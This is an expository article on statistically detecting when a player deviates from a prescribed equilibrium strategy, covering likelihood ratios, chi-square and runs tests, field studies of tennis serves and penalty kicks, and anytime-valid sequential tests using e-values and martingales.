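# Detecting a Deviation from an Equilibrium Strategy by Observing Play

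## What is being watched, and what counts as a deviation?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In many games a good strategy is partly random. A rock-paper-scissors player will lose if an opponent can guess the next move, so sensible advice gives the player a probability for each move instead of telling it which move to make. It is hard to check whether the player has followed this advice, because an observer sees only the moves, and almost any short run of moves could have come from the recommended strategy or from a quite different one. Detecting a deviation is therefore a statistical problem of judging how well a whole record of play fits the recommended strategy.

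The same problem arises outside game theory, and *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Financial auditors use trends or regression models to predict a firm's figures, and investigate results that fit poorly. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's Athlete Biological Passport programme, officials follow an athlete's biological markers over time and ask whether natural variation could explain the changes. Both auditors and doping officials build a case from many noisy observations rather than by catching someone in the act, and both can wrongly suspect an honest firm or a clean athlete.

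### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In a repeated game, the same players play the game round after round. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* distinguishes pure strategies, such as always playing rock, from mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the pure ones, such as playing each move with probability 1/3.

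A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and chosen independently, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. That is, for every player i and every alternative action a′, E[u(a, others)] ≥ E[u(a′, others)], where u is player i's payoff, a is the action that player i's strategy produces, and the others draw their actions from their equilibrium strategies. It is enough to check single actions, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected payoffs of its actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Against an opponent who does this, every move wins, loses and ties equally often, so no move does better than another.

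In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players may condition their actions on signals from a common source. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, both get 0. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both swerve, each gets 6. A third party could coordinate them by drawing one of three equally likely cards, marked "both swerve", "only the first dares" and "only the second dares", and telling each driver only that driver's own part. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is as likely to dare as to swerve, so swerving gets 4 on average and daring gets 3.5. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so daring gets 7 and swerving gets 6. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, slightly more than the 4⅔ each would get in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium.

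Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. A looser concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, requires only that no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the signal. It matters because the play of learning programs can approach it. A player's regret is what the player would have gained by playing some other action against the moves the others made. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) restates the result that when all players learn so that their average regret tends to zero, their combined record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

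These examples all repeat one unchanging game, but in a stochastic game the situation, called the state, changes with play. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953 and proved that it has a stationary equilibrium, in which behaviour depends on the current state and not on the date (Solan and Vieille 2015, *Stochastic games*). *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* uses a version with two states, in each of which two players face a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by more than 1, and the other player gains more in the rich state than in the poor one. The players' moves also help determine the next state. Under one possible rule, mutual cooperation leads to the rich state and anything else leads to the poor one.

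A strategy for such a game is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose a policy prescribes cooperation with probability 0.9 in the rich state and 0.5 in the poor one. An agent that cooperates in 70% of all rounds may or may not be following the policy, depending on how the rounds divide between the states. So the observer has to compare each move with the probabilities for the state in which the agent made it.

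### Forbidden moves and permitted moves

The support of a strategy is the set of actions to which it gives a positive probability. A single action outside the support reveals a deviation, since a complying agent would never take it. Capitaine and colleagues point out that this is the only case in which an observer who sees only actions can be certain of a deviation. In the card version of chicken, no card assigns "dare" to both drivers, so a single round in which both dare proves that at least one of them disobeyed, though not which. This certainty assumes that agents never make mistakes. An observer who expects occasional mistakes should give every action some small probability, and an action outside the support is then very strong evidence of a deviation instead of proof.

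A single permitted move cannot show that an agent has deviated, because a complying agent will also make that move sooner or later. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves are in the support of the equilibrium strategy, so any finite sequence of moves is possible under it.

Ten rocks in a row look suspicious because other strategies the player might be using, such as "always play rock", would produce them far more often than the equilibrium strategy would. Their low probability under the equilibrium strategy is not enough to suggest a deviation, because every particular sequence of ten moves has the same probability, 1 in 59,049. Evidence of deviation always depends on comparing strategies in this way, and most of the vocabulary of testing exists to make the comparison exact.

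### A player who favours rock

This report uses rock, paper, scissors as its example throughout. The prescribed strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. The deviator plays rock with probability 1/2 and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each, choosing independently in each round.

The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the agent is following the prescribed strategy. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) stresses that this requires both the right frequencies and choices that are independent from one round to the next. A player who repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move with the right frequency but is still deviating, and an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round.

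A test is a rule for when to declare a deviation. Suppose that the observer watches three moves and raises the alarm if all three are rock. A complying agent triggers a false alarm with probability 1/27, or about 4%. The rock-heavy player triggers the alarm with probability 1/8, which is the test's power against this deviation. The test misses this player seven times in eight, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of compliance. The observer could instead raise the alarm at two or more rocks, which increases the power to 1/2 but also increases the false-alarm rate to 7/27, or about 26%.

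The observer can use every move in a longer record by computing a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed moves under the alternative strategy divided by their probability under the prescribed one.

| Move | Prescribed probability | Deviator's probability | Likelihood ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | +0.405 |
| Paper | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.288 |
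| Scissors | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.288 |

Because the rounds are independent, the ratios multiply. Twenty moves with ten rocks give (3/2)¹⁰ × (3/4)¹⁰, so the record is about 3.2 times as probable under the deviation as under compliance. Twenty moves with seven rocks give about 0.4, which favours compliance. If the agent complies, the expected ratio for a single move is 1/3 × 3/2 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 1, so its moves do not raise the ratio on average.

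The logarithms add where the ratios multiply, and this leads to the most useful single number in the subject. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log likelihood ratio per move when the alternative is true. For the rock-heavy player it is

½ ln(3/2) + ¼ ln(3/4) + ¼ ln(3/4) ≈ 0.059 nats per move,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. At that pace the likelihood ratio doubles about every twelve moves. When the agent complies, the average log ratio is −0.057 per move, and the evidence drifts the other way at nearly the same speed.

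These drifts are slow. Each move by the deviator raises the log ratio by 0.405 or lowers it by 0.288, with equal chances, so the typical swing around the average is about six times the drift. A player who chooses rock 1.5 times as often as the rules prescribe can therefore go undetected for quite a while.

The KL divergence is infinite if the alternative strategy includes a forbidden move, meaning an action with a prescribed probability of zero, because the ratio for that action is infinite. Gauthier and colleagues exclude this case when they derive how long detection takes, since one such move is enough to reveal the deviation. In a stochastic game, they average the divergence over states, weighted by how often play under the deviation visits each one. An agent that deviates only in a rarely visited state therefore leaves little evidence per round, even if it deviates sharply there.

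Strictly, any strategy other than the prescribed one is a deviation, even (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) when the prescribed strategy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). No realistic record of play would reveal a difference that small. Capitaine and colleagues call it "extremely hard, if not hopeless" to detect deviations arbitrarily close to the agreed strategy, and require their tests to catch only those beyond a chosen distance. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) instead builds a tolerance into the null hypothesis. The players are the observers, and each one tests whether the opponents' strategies lie within a set distance of what that player believes them to be. The choice of tolerance should depend on how much harm a small deviation can do as much as on what a test can detect.

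### Why an agent would deviate at all

It is odd to look for deviations from a Nash equilibrium, because players seem to have no reason to deviate. By definition, a player cannot gain by deviating while the others comply. Against an opponent who plays (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the rock-heavy player averages exactly 0 per round, just as a complying player would. Deviating is also risky. An opponent who notices can switch to paper, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, and so win an average of 1/4 per round.

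A player facing a weak opponent might deviate, because an equilibrium guarantees that deviating won't pay off only if the others comply. Ganzfried imagines an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If those frequencies persist, always playing scissors earns 0.35 per round, while the equilibrium strategy still earns 0. One program that works this way starts with an approximate equilibrium strategy, observes its opponent, and then plays the best response to its model of that opponent. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, it won significantly more from weak opponents than equilibrium play did, but a strong opponent can feign weakness and then exploit its response. Deviating to exploit a weak opponent is evidence that the player is trying to win more, and may not indicate anything worse.

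An agent may also have different goals from those the observer assumes. The equilibrium depends on the players' payoffs, and a player whom a third party has bribed to lose has different payoffs. Other agents change because someone has tampered with them or a developer has retrained them. Learning agents may change without outside interference, by updating their objectives or adopting new strategies as they go, and Gauthier and colleagues note that collective behaviour can then move away from equilibrium gradually or abruptly.

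Several agents may also deviate at once. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, based his theory on "the absence of coalitions", with each participant acting independently and without communication. In his equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may gain by changing together. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to refuse to cooperate, yet both would do better if they both cooperated.

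The oddity disappears when the prescribed strategy is not an equilibrium of the single round. If two players agree to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, either one can gain in a single round by defecting, and only the prospect of later punishment keeps them cooperating. Capitaine and colleagues study this arrangement.

Because players deviate for different reasons, an observer should not look only for profitable deviations. The player who chooses rock too often gains nothing against an opponent who complies, but has still deviated from the prescribed strategy.

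### Compliance and equilibrium

So far the observer has known a particular strategy and asked whether the agent follows it. Gauthier and colleagues call this compliance testing, and suggest using it for automated trading under a risk policy and autonomous driving under coordination rules. The observer needs to know the prescribed probabilities but not the payoffs. An observer may instead ask whether the play is any equilibrium at all. To test this, the observer doesn't need prescribed probabilities but must know the payoffs, including those for actions that nobody took.

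Agents can deviate from their instructions and still play a Nash equilibrium. Two drivers who are supposed to play the mixed equilibrium of chicken, for example, might settle into a habit in which the first always dares and the second always swerves, which is another Nash equilibrium. Agents can also comply with a policy that was never an equilibrium, perhaps because its designer miscalculated.

Compliance is usually easier to check than equilibrium. Verifying equilibrium directly in a stochastic game requires knowing how whole alternative courses of play would have turned out. Gauthier and colleagues regard this as computationally intractable and test compliance instead. Even in a simple repeated game, a perfectly sharp equilibrium test is impossible because some approximate equilibria have non-equilibria arbitrarily close to them, as Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013) observe in *Empirical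 Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*.

The rock-heavy player shows that the two questions can have different answers. Against a complying opponent, that player has no better move and so no regret in expectation. The play is still not an equilibrium, because the opponent, who did comply, would earn 1/4 per round by switching to paper.

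## What can a fixed record of play show?

Testing is simplest when the observer decides in advance how many moves to watch and gives one verdict at the end. The observer also chooses a significance level, the false-alarm rate allowed for the test, which is usually 5%. That rate holds for a single look at the record. An observer who repeats the test after every move and stops at the first result that indicates a deviation will accuse far more than 5% of complying agents.

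### Counting the moves

Karl Pearson's chi-square test compares how often the agent chose each action with how often a complying agent would choose it on average. The test statistic is

T = Σ (nⱼ − n pⱼ)² / (n pⱼ),

where n is the number of moves, nⱼ is the number of times the agent chose action j, and pⱼ is the prescribed probability of that action. In rock-paper-scissors, a complying agent produces a T above 5.99 in about 5% of long records, so the observer raises the alarm above that value.

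Over 100 moves, the rock-heavy player averages 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, and a record with exactly those counts gives T = 12.5. Chance sometimes lowers the number of rocks enough to hide the deviation, so the test's power is about 89%. With only 50 moves, it is about 59%.

Smaller deviations take much longer records to detect, because the number of moves needed grows with the inverse square of the deviation. If a player chooses rock with probability 5/12, halfway between 1/3 and 1/2, the test needs about 400 moves to detect the deviation as reliably as it would at 1/2.

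### Looking for one particular deviation

The chi-square test is designed to detect any change in the frequencies. An observer who suspects one specific alternative strategy can do better by reporting a deviation when the likelihood ratio of that strategy to the equilibrium strategy is high. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that when both strategies are fully specified, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power.

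The observer has to choose which records will trigger the alarm. Each record chosen adds its probability under the prescribed strategy to the false-alarm rate, and its probability under the deviation to the power. The observer therefore gets the most power for a given false-alarm rate by choosing the records with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability under the deviation divided by the probability under the prescribed strategy.

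For the rock-heavy player, paper and scissors have the same likelihood ratio, so only the number of rocks matters. The best test at the 5% level raises the alarm at 42 or more rocks in 100 moves. A complying agent plays that many rocks about 4.4% of the time, and the rock-heavy player does so about 96% of the time. A record of 43 rocks, 30 papers and 27 scissors triggers this alarm but not the chi-square one, because its T is only 4.3.

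The test with the extra power would almost always miss a player who favours paper by the same margin. That player chooses rock only a quarter of the time and will reach 42 rocks in fewer than one record in a thousand. The chi-square test would still detect the deviation 89% of the time.

An alarm at the 5% level can also be based on weak evidence. A record with exactly 42 rocks is only 1.4 times as probable under the deviation as under compliance. If one agent in ten were rock-heavy and the rest complied, about 29% of the alarms from this test would involve complying agents.

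### Patterns from one move to the next

Neither of these tests uses the order of the moves, so both would fail to detect the player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The observer can catch such a player by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same move. The sequence rock, rock, paper, scissors, scissors has three runs. Too many runs mean the player switches moves too often, and too few mean the player repeats them too often.

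With 20 of each move in random order, the expected number of runs is 41, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. The cycling player has 60 runs, more than five standard deviations above that.

Ganzfried combined the two kinds of test, running each at the 2.5% level so that the total false-alarm rate is at most 5%. He applied them to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The combined test rejected the equilibrium strategy for 195 of them. For 168 of these people, only the runs test rejected it, which means that the frequencies of their moves were acceptable but the order was not. Only the chi-square test rejected it for 17, and both tests did for the other 10.

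In 50 moves, the test could not distinguish the play of the other 305 people, or 61%, from the equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried concludes that they were following that strategy, but the result doesn't establish this. With 50 moves and a 2.5% significance level, the chi-square half of the test would miss the rock-heavy player slightly more than half the time. These people were also trying to beat the computer, and nobody had asked them to play at random.

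A runs test may also miss a player who reacts to the opponent's last move, or whose choices depend on the move before last. Researchers often add a regression that predicts each choice from both players' earlier choices, but this finds only the patterns they think to include.

### How many moves are enough?

Rock-paper-scissors has three actions, but a trading program or a poker player may have thousands. Statisticians call the general problem identity testing. The observer wants to distinguish a known distribution over k actions from every distribution at least ε away in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The rock-heavy player is 1/6 away from the prescribed strategy.

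For fixed error rates, the number of independent moves needed is √k/ε², up to a constant factor. Liam Paninski proved this for the uniform distribution in 2008, and Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant later extended the analysis to any known distribution. The formula describes the hardest cases, and a strategy that concentrates on a few actions can be easier to test.

Because of the square root, testing takes far fewer moves than estimating an unknown strategy to the same accuracy, which takes on the order of k/ε² moves. With 10,000 actions and ε = 0.1, testing takes about 10,000 moves and estimation about a million, again leaving out constant factors. An observer can therefore establish that an agent is not following the prescribed strategy long before knowing which strategy it is using instead.

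For a uniform strategy, the test can count pairs of matching moves. Two moves by a complying agent match with probability 1/k. If the agent's actual strategy is ε away from uniform, it plays some actions too often, and two moves match with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. A record of n moves contains about n²/2 pairs, so the deviation produces at least 2ε²n²/k extra matches on average. Under compliance, the number of matches typically varies by about n/√(2k). The extra matches clearly exceed this variation once n is a modest multiple of √k/ε².

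Testing for patterns over time in this way takes many more moves. A player's moves over five rounds of rock-paper-scissors can form 3⁵ = 243 different sequences. To catch any pattern within five rounds, an observer can treat each block of five as a single action. This takes about nine times as many blocks as a simple frequency test takes moves at the same ε, or about 45 times as many moves. Most tests of serial dependence therefore check for only a few likely patterns, such as switching too often.

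### People in the laboratory

Economists have used such tests to check whether people play as equilibrium theory predicts. In an experiment that Barry O'Neill published in 1987, each of 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. Each player chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2.

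O'Neill thought the results broadly supported the theory. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined his data and found less support. ("Minimax" play is the same as equilibrium play in games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss.) They found strong serial correlation in the players' choices, and several players were responding to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this as a sign that the players had concluded their opponents were not playing the equilibrium. They found no evidence that play moved closer to equilibrium with experience.

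Win rates also provide an indirect test of play in such a game. If the opponent follows the equilibrium strategy, every action that a player uses should win equally often, so a difference between the player's win rates points to a deviation by the opponent. Walker and Wooders applied this test to O'Neill's data in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* and rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 subjects at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 2.5 rejections. In one pair, a subject played the joker in 72% of rounds instead of the equilibrium 40%, and the opponent won 83% of the time with the joker and 21% with the other cards. A runs test rejected independence for 15 subjects, 13 of whom switched too often.

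When two people play each other, it is hard to tell which one drew the other away from equilibrium. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) avoided this problem by secretly replacing one of the two players with a program. In one of their games, the equilibrium strategy for both players is to choose left with probability 2/3. From round 24 of 200 onwards, every subject faced a program that played this strategy. The researchers tested each subject's last 100 choices and rejected equilibrium play if the share of left was below 58% or above 76%. They rejected it for 6 of the 15 subjects in one role and 14 of the 15 in the other.

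Over a hundred rounds, the test would catch someone who chose left half the time, a fairly large mistake, about 93% of the time. But these subjects lost nothing by their mistakes, because their opponent kept to the equilibrium.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have more practice than laboratory subjects and much more at stake. A tennis server wants to keep the receiver guessing between left and right. The researcher doesn't know the equilibrium probabilities, which depend on the two players' abilities, and cannot see which side the receiver anticipated. But the researcher can observe the server's win rate on each side, and the two rates should be equal if the receiver is guessing in the equilibrium proportions.

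In 2001, Walker and Wooders tested this on 3,026 first serves from ten major championship matches. They treated each combination of server and side of the court as a separate game, which gave them 40 games. They rejected equal win rates in only one game, when chance would produce two rejections. The order of the serves fitted the theory less well. They rejected independence in five games, and a test of all 40 together rejected it with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that independent choices would produce such an extreme result only once in a thousand times. Like O'Neill's subjects, the players tended to switch too often.

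Walker and Wooders simulated a game in which the receiver should anticipate a serve to the left two-thirds of the time. If all the receivers instead did so half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right, and the test on 40 games would detect this with probability 0.58. So the players may have been close to equilibrium, but the test could easily have missed a substantial error.

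Penalty kicks in football offer a cleaner game because the kicker and goalkeeper must choose at nearly the same moment and the result is immediate. However, most players take few of them. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) collected 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues and mainly tested predictions that still hold when data from different players are pooled. They found, for example, that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, as their model predicts.

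Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 kicks and tested the 42 kickers and goalkeepers who took part in at least 30 each. He rejected equal success rates for three players and serial independence for two, where 2.1 rejections would be expected in each case if every player followed the theory. These results fit the theory very well, but the individual records were short. One kicker scored on 93% of his 14 kicks to one side and 69% of his 26 kicks to the other, and equal success rates still could not be rejected for him at the 5% level.

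Pooling the players gave the test more power. If opponents had chosen the two sides equally often, instead of roughly 60:40, the joint test would have detected the difference with probability 0.70 for kickers and 0.92 for goalkeepers. But Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) point out a problem with pooling in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*. A kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so the right probabilities may differ from kick to kick. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided this problem by having the same pairs of junior players face each other repeatedly, and his results were also consistent with the theory.

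It is less clear that athletes carry this skill away from the pitch. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, reported that professionals also played very close to equilibrium in a laboratory version of their game. Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate the result in 2010, and Wooders argued the same year that the original data were inconsistent with equilibrium.

### Half a million serves

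Gauriot and colleagues used far more data than any of these studies. They had 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches, which a ball-tracking system recorded between 2005 and 2009. For men, they had 226,298 first serves in 7,198 separate games of the kind Walker and Wooders studied.

Such a large collection of short records needs a more careful test. Walker and Wooders tested their 40 games together by checking whether the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the theory is true. They calculated the p-values with an approximation that works best for long records, and its errors were too small to matter with 40 games. But in a simulation with 7,000 games of 30 serves each, the same method rejected equilibrium play every time, even though the simulated receivers were following the equilibrium exactly. Gauriot and colleagues replaced the approximation with an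 exact calculation, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 5%.

Their test was also much more sensitive. In the simulated game where the receiver should anticipate left two-thirds of the time, 7,000 games gave the test a 0.85 probability of detecting receivers who did so 65% of the time. With 40 games, even the improved test would have only a 0.13 probability of detecting a much larger error, where receivers anticipated left 60% of the time.

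Despite this power, the men's win rates matched the theory. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, for example, servers won 65.0% of points when serving left and 64.7% when serving right. The women's results were less clear. The exact test is partly randomised, and it rejected equal win rates on first serves in about 45% of repeated runs on the same data. When the researchers divided the women by ranking, they found no sign of deviation by the higher-ranked receivers but decisively rejected equal win rates for the lower-ranked ones.

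Small samples can hide a deviation, as the order of the serves shows most clearly. Men switched sides significantly too often in 7.0% of their games and too rarely in 2.9%, whereas independent choices would produce about 2.5% of each. An observer who watched one match would usually have noticed nothing, but across all the games the evidence against independence was very strong for both men and women. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that after serving right, a man who serves equally often to each side will serve right again with probability 0.42, and a woman with probability 0.34, a pattern that a receiver who knew of it could exploit.

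The large sample reveals a habit common among the players, but it doesn't show which players have it. An observer judging one agent can use only that agent's record, unless there are many copies of the agent to watch.

More data also allow a researcher to test a more detailed theory, which can reverse the conclusion. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) added serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction, and let the chance of winning depend on the score and the two previous first serves. With about ten times as many serves per pair of players as Walker and Wooders had, they rejected equal win rates for most of the elite men they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They calculate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better, if Djokovic did not adapt.

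A gain that large looks implausible for a player of Nadal's experience, and choosing the best of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate gains. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by repeating the calculation with other values that fitted the data, and the improvement remained. The gain is large partly because small advantages add up over a service game. A player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games.

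Their model also affects how to interpret the switching. If repeating a serve changes its chance of success, choices that depend on earlier serves may be part of an equilibrium, so what Gauriot and colleagues count as a deviation may not be one. Observing more serves will not settle this disagreement alone, because it is about what the equilibrium strategy is. An observer given the prescribed probabilities in advance does not have this problem.

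### Players that test each other

In all these studies, an outsider examined the record after play ended. A player can also test an opponent during the game and use the result to decide what to do next.

Ganzfried proposes adding such a test to programs that start with the equilibrium strategy and later use a model of the opponent to exploit them. The program would exploit only an opponent who failed the test, and would otherwise keep playing the equilibrium strategy. This reduces the risk of abandoning a safe strategy because of a chance run of moves. It offers less protection against an opponent who feigns weakness, and an opponent who passes the only test can deviate freely afterwards.

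In 2003, Dean Foster and Peyton Young used repeated tests to explain how players might find an equilibrium without knowing one another's payoffs. Each player starts with a hypothesis about how the others choose, and plays a nearly best response to it. From time to time, the player compares a batch of observed moves with the hypothesis. If they differ too much, the player picks a new hypothesis at random.

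When a player's hypothesis is badly wrong, a long enough batch will usually expose the error, and the player will search for another hypothesis. When everyone's hypothesis is nearly right, everyone is nearly best-responding to what the others actually do, so play is close to a Nash equilibrium and the hypotheses seldom fail their tests. Foster and Young proved that with suitable tolerances and long enough batches, play is close to equilibrium almost all of the time. It doesn't stay there forever, because a false alarm will eventually make some player search again. The random search can take a very long time in a large game.

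Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's algorithm AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") avoids the search by calculating an equilibrium in advance. It begins by playing its part of the equilibrium, and checks at the end of each batch whether everyone's frequencies of play are close enough to it. If they aren't, it checks whether the others are at least stationary, keeping the same probabilities from one batch to the next. If so, it learns to play a best response to them. If they seem to be changing, it starts again from the equilibrium.

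An algorithm that tests forever at a fixed false-alarm rate would keep restarting without cause. AWESOME therefore makes its batches longer and its tolerances narrower over time, on a schedule that leaves a positive probability of never making a false rejection. Each restart gives it another chance to avoid false rejections from then on, so the restarts eventually end. This let Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the algorithm learns to respond optimally to stationary opponents, and that it converges to a Nash equilibrium when all the players use it. But the batches grow without limit, so an opponent who changes strategy early in a late batch can deviate for a very long time before the next test.

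## How can the observer test after every move without raising too many false alarms?

An observer could avoid the long waits between AWESOME's tests by testing after every move. But repeating a fixed-sample test this often makes false alarms far more common.

### Why repeated tests accuse nearly everyone

If an observer keeps repeating a 5% test as a compliant agent's record grows, each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. The false-alarm rate keeps rising, though more slowly than it would with fresh data each time, because successive looks share most of their data. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the rates that Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for equally spaced looks: 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000.

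If the record can grow without limit, the false-alarm rate reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes in a discussion of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. This happens even if the observer looks only after 10 moves, 100 moves, 1,000 moves and so on. At each look, nine-tenths of the moves are new, so the agent faces a nearly fresh 5% risk of a false alarm. Because the agent faces this risk infinitely many times, a false alarm will eventually occur.

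Medical researchers deal with this by using a stricter significance level at each look. As *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts, McPherson calculated that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that using a level of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Later methods let researchers change the number and timing of looks during a trial, as long as they don't base the changes on the data. That condition is awkward for someone monitoring an agent, who may have no planned end point and may want another look precisely because the last few moves were suspicious.

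### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a better method during the Second World War. He described it in a restricted report dated September 1943, but could not publish it until 1945 because the US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep it from the enemy.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the likelihood ratio after every move and compares it with two thresholds. The observer reports a deviation if the ratio reaches the upper threshold, reports compliance if it falls to the lower one, and otherwise waits for the next move. With thresholds of 1/α and β, the false-alarm rate is at most α and the chance of missing the specified deviation is at most β.

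Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, show how much data this can save. In their example, a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to keep both error rates at 5%. In simulations, Wald's test with thresholds of 20 and 0.05 needed an average of 138 tosses when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. It needed only 76 when the coin landed heads 65% of the time, a stronger bias than the test was designed to detect. At 55%, Wald's test took 235 tosses on average, and both tests found the bias only about half the time.

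The reduction is similar in rock-paper-scissors. With the same thresholds, Wald's test reaches a decision about the rock-heavy player after about 50 moves on average, while the best fixed-sample test needed about 100 for similar error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test also requires stronger evidence for each accusation. In the coin example, the fixed-sample test reports a bias whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.96, while Wald's test reports one only when the ratio is at least 20.

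The lower threshold is useful for someone who has to accept or reject a batch of goods and move on, but less so for monitoring an agent, which could deviate freely once cleared. The observer can instead drop the lower threshold and keep watching until the test raises an alarm. This catches the rock-heavy player with certainty, because that player's log likelihood ratio rises by an average of 0.059 per move and will eventually pass any threshold. Most complying agents will never trigger the alarm, however long the observer watches.

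### A gambler who bets against compliance

An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each of the agent's moves at odds that are fair if the agent complies. In rock-paper-scissors, a bet on the correct move returns three times the stake. The gambler suspects that the agent favours rock, so before every move he puts half of his money on rock and a quarter each on paper and scissors. His wealth is multiplied by 3 × 1/2 = 3/2 if the agent plays rock, and by 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 if it plays paper or scissors.

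These multipliers are the likelihood ratios for the rock-heavy player, so the gambler's wealth always equals the likelihood ratio of the whole record.

If the agent complies, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next move equals the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a martingale. If the expected next value is always at most the current value, the process is a supermartingale. The gambler's wealth at any point is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

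In 1939, Jean Ville proved that if a nonnegative martingale or supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An observer who raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 100 will therefore accuse at most 1% of complying agents, even if the observer checks after every move forever.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 100, or after n moves if that comes first. Stopping means keeping the money, so it can't make fair bets profitable, and the expected final wealth is still 1. The final wealth is at least 100 if the gambler reached 100, and it is never negative. So 100 times the probability of reaching 100 within n moves is at most 1, and the probability is at most 1%. This holds for every n, so it also holds with no limit on the number of moves.

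In this example the guarantee is nearly tight. The last move before an alarm multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most 3/2, so the gambler has between 100 and 150 at the alarm. If a complying agent never triggers an alarm, the gambler's wealth shrinks towards zero. The gambler's average wealth against a complying agent has to be 1, so the true false-alarm rate is between 1/150 and 1/100.

After 100 moves by a complying agent, the gambler typically has about 0.0035 left, far below the expected wealth of 1. The average is that high only because the gambler wins a great deal in a few lucky runs.

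Wald planned a single stopping rule, but Ramdas and Wang stress that the likelihood ratio is valid evidence at any stopping time, including an unplanned one. The observer can stop early because the budget has run out, or continue because the record looks suspicious. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and call methods that permit it anytime-valid. The observer must still fix each bet before seeing the move. If the observer waits for a run of paper and then calculates what a bet on paper would have earned, there is no guarantee against false alarms.

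### Monitoring several agents in a changing game

Gauthier and colleagues use this method to test compliance in stochastic games. For each player i, the observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the player's moves:

Mᵢ = ∏ₜ π′ᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) / πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the state in round t, aₜ is the player's action, πᵢ is the prescribed policy and π′ᵢ is the suspected alternative.

For example, suppose the policy prescribes cooperation with probability 0.9 in the rich state and 0.5 in the poor one, and the observer suspects that the agent ignores the state and cooperates with probability 0.7. Cooperation in the rich state multiplies the evidence by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, which favours compliance. Cooperation in the poor state multiplies it by 1.4, which favours the deviation. Refusing to cooperate in the rich state triples the evidence.

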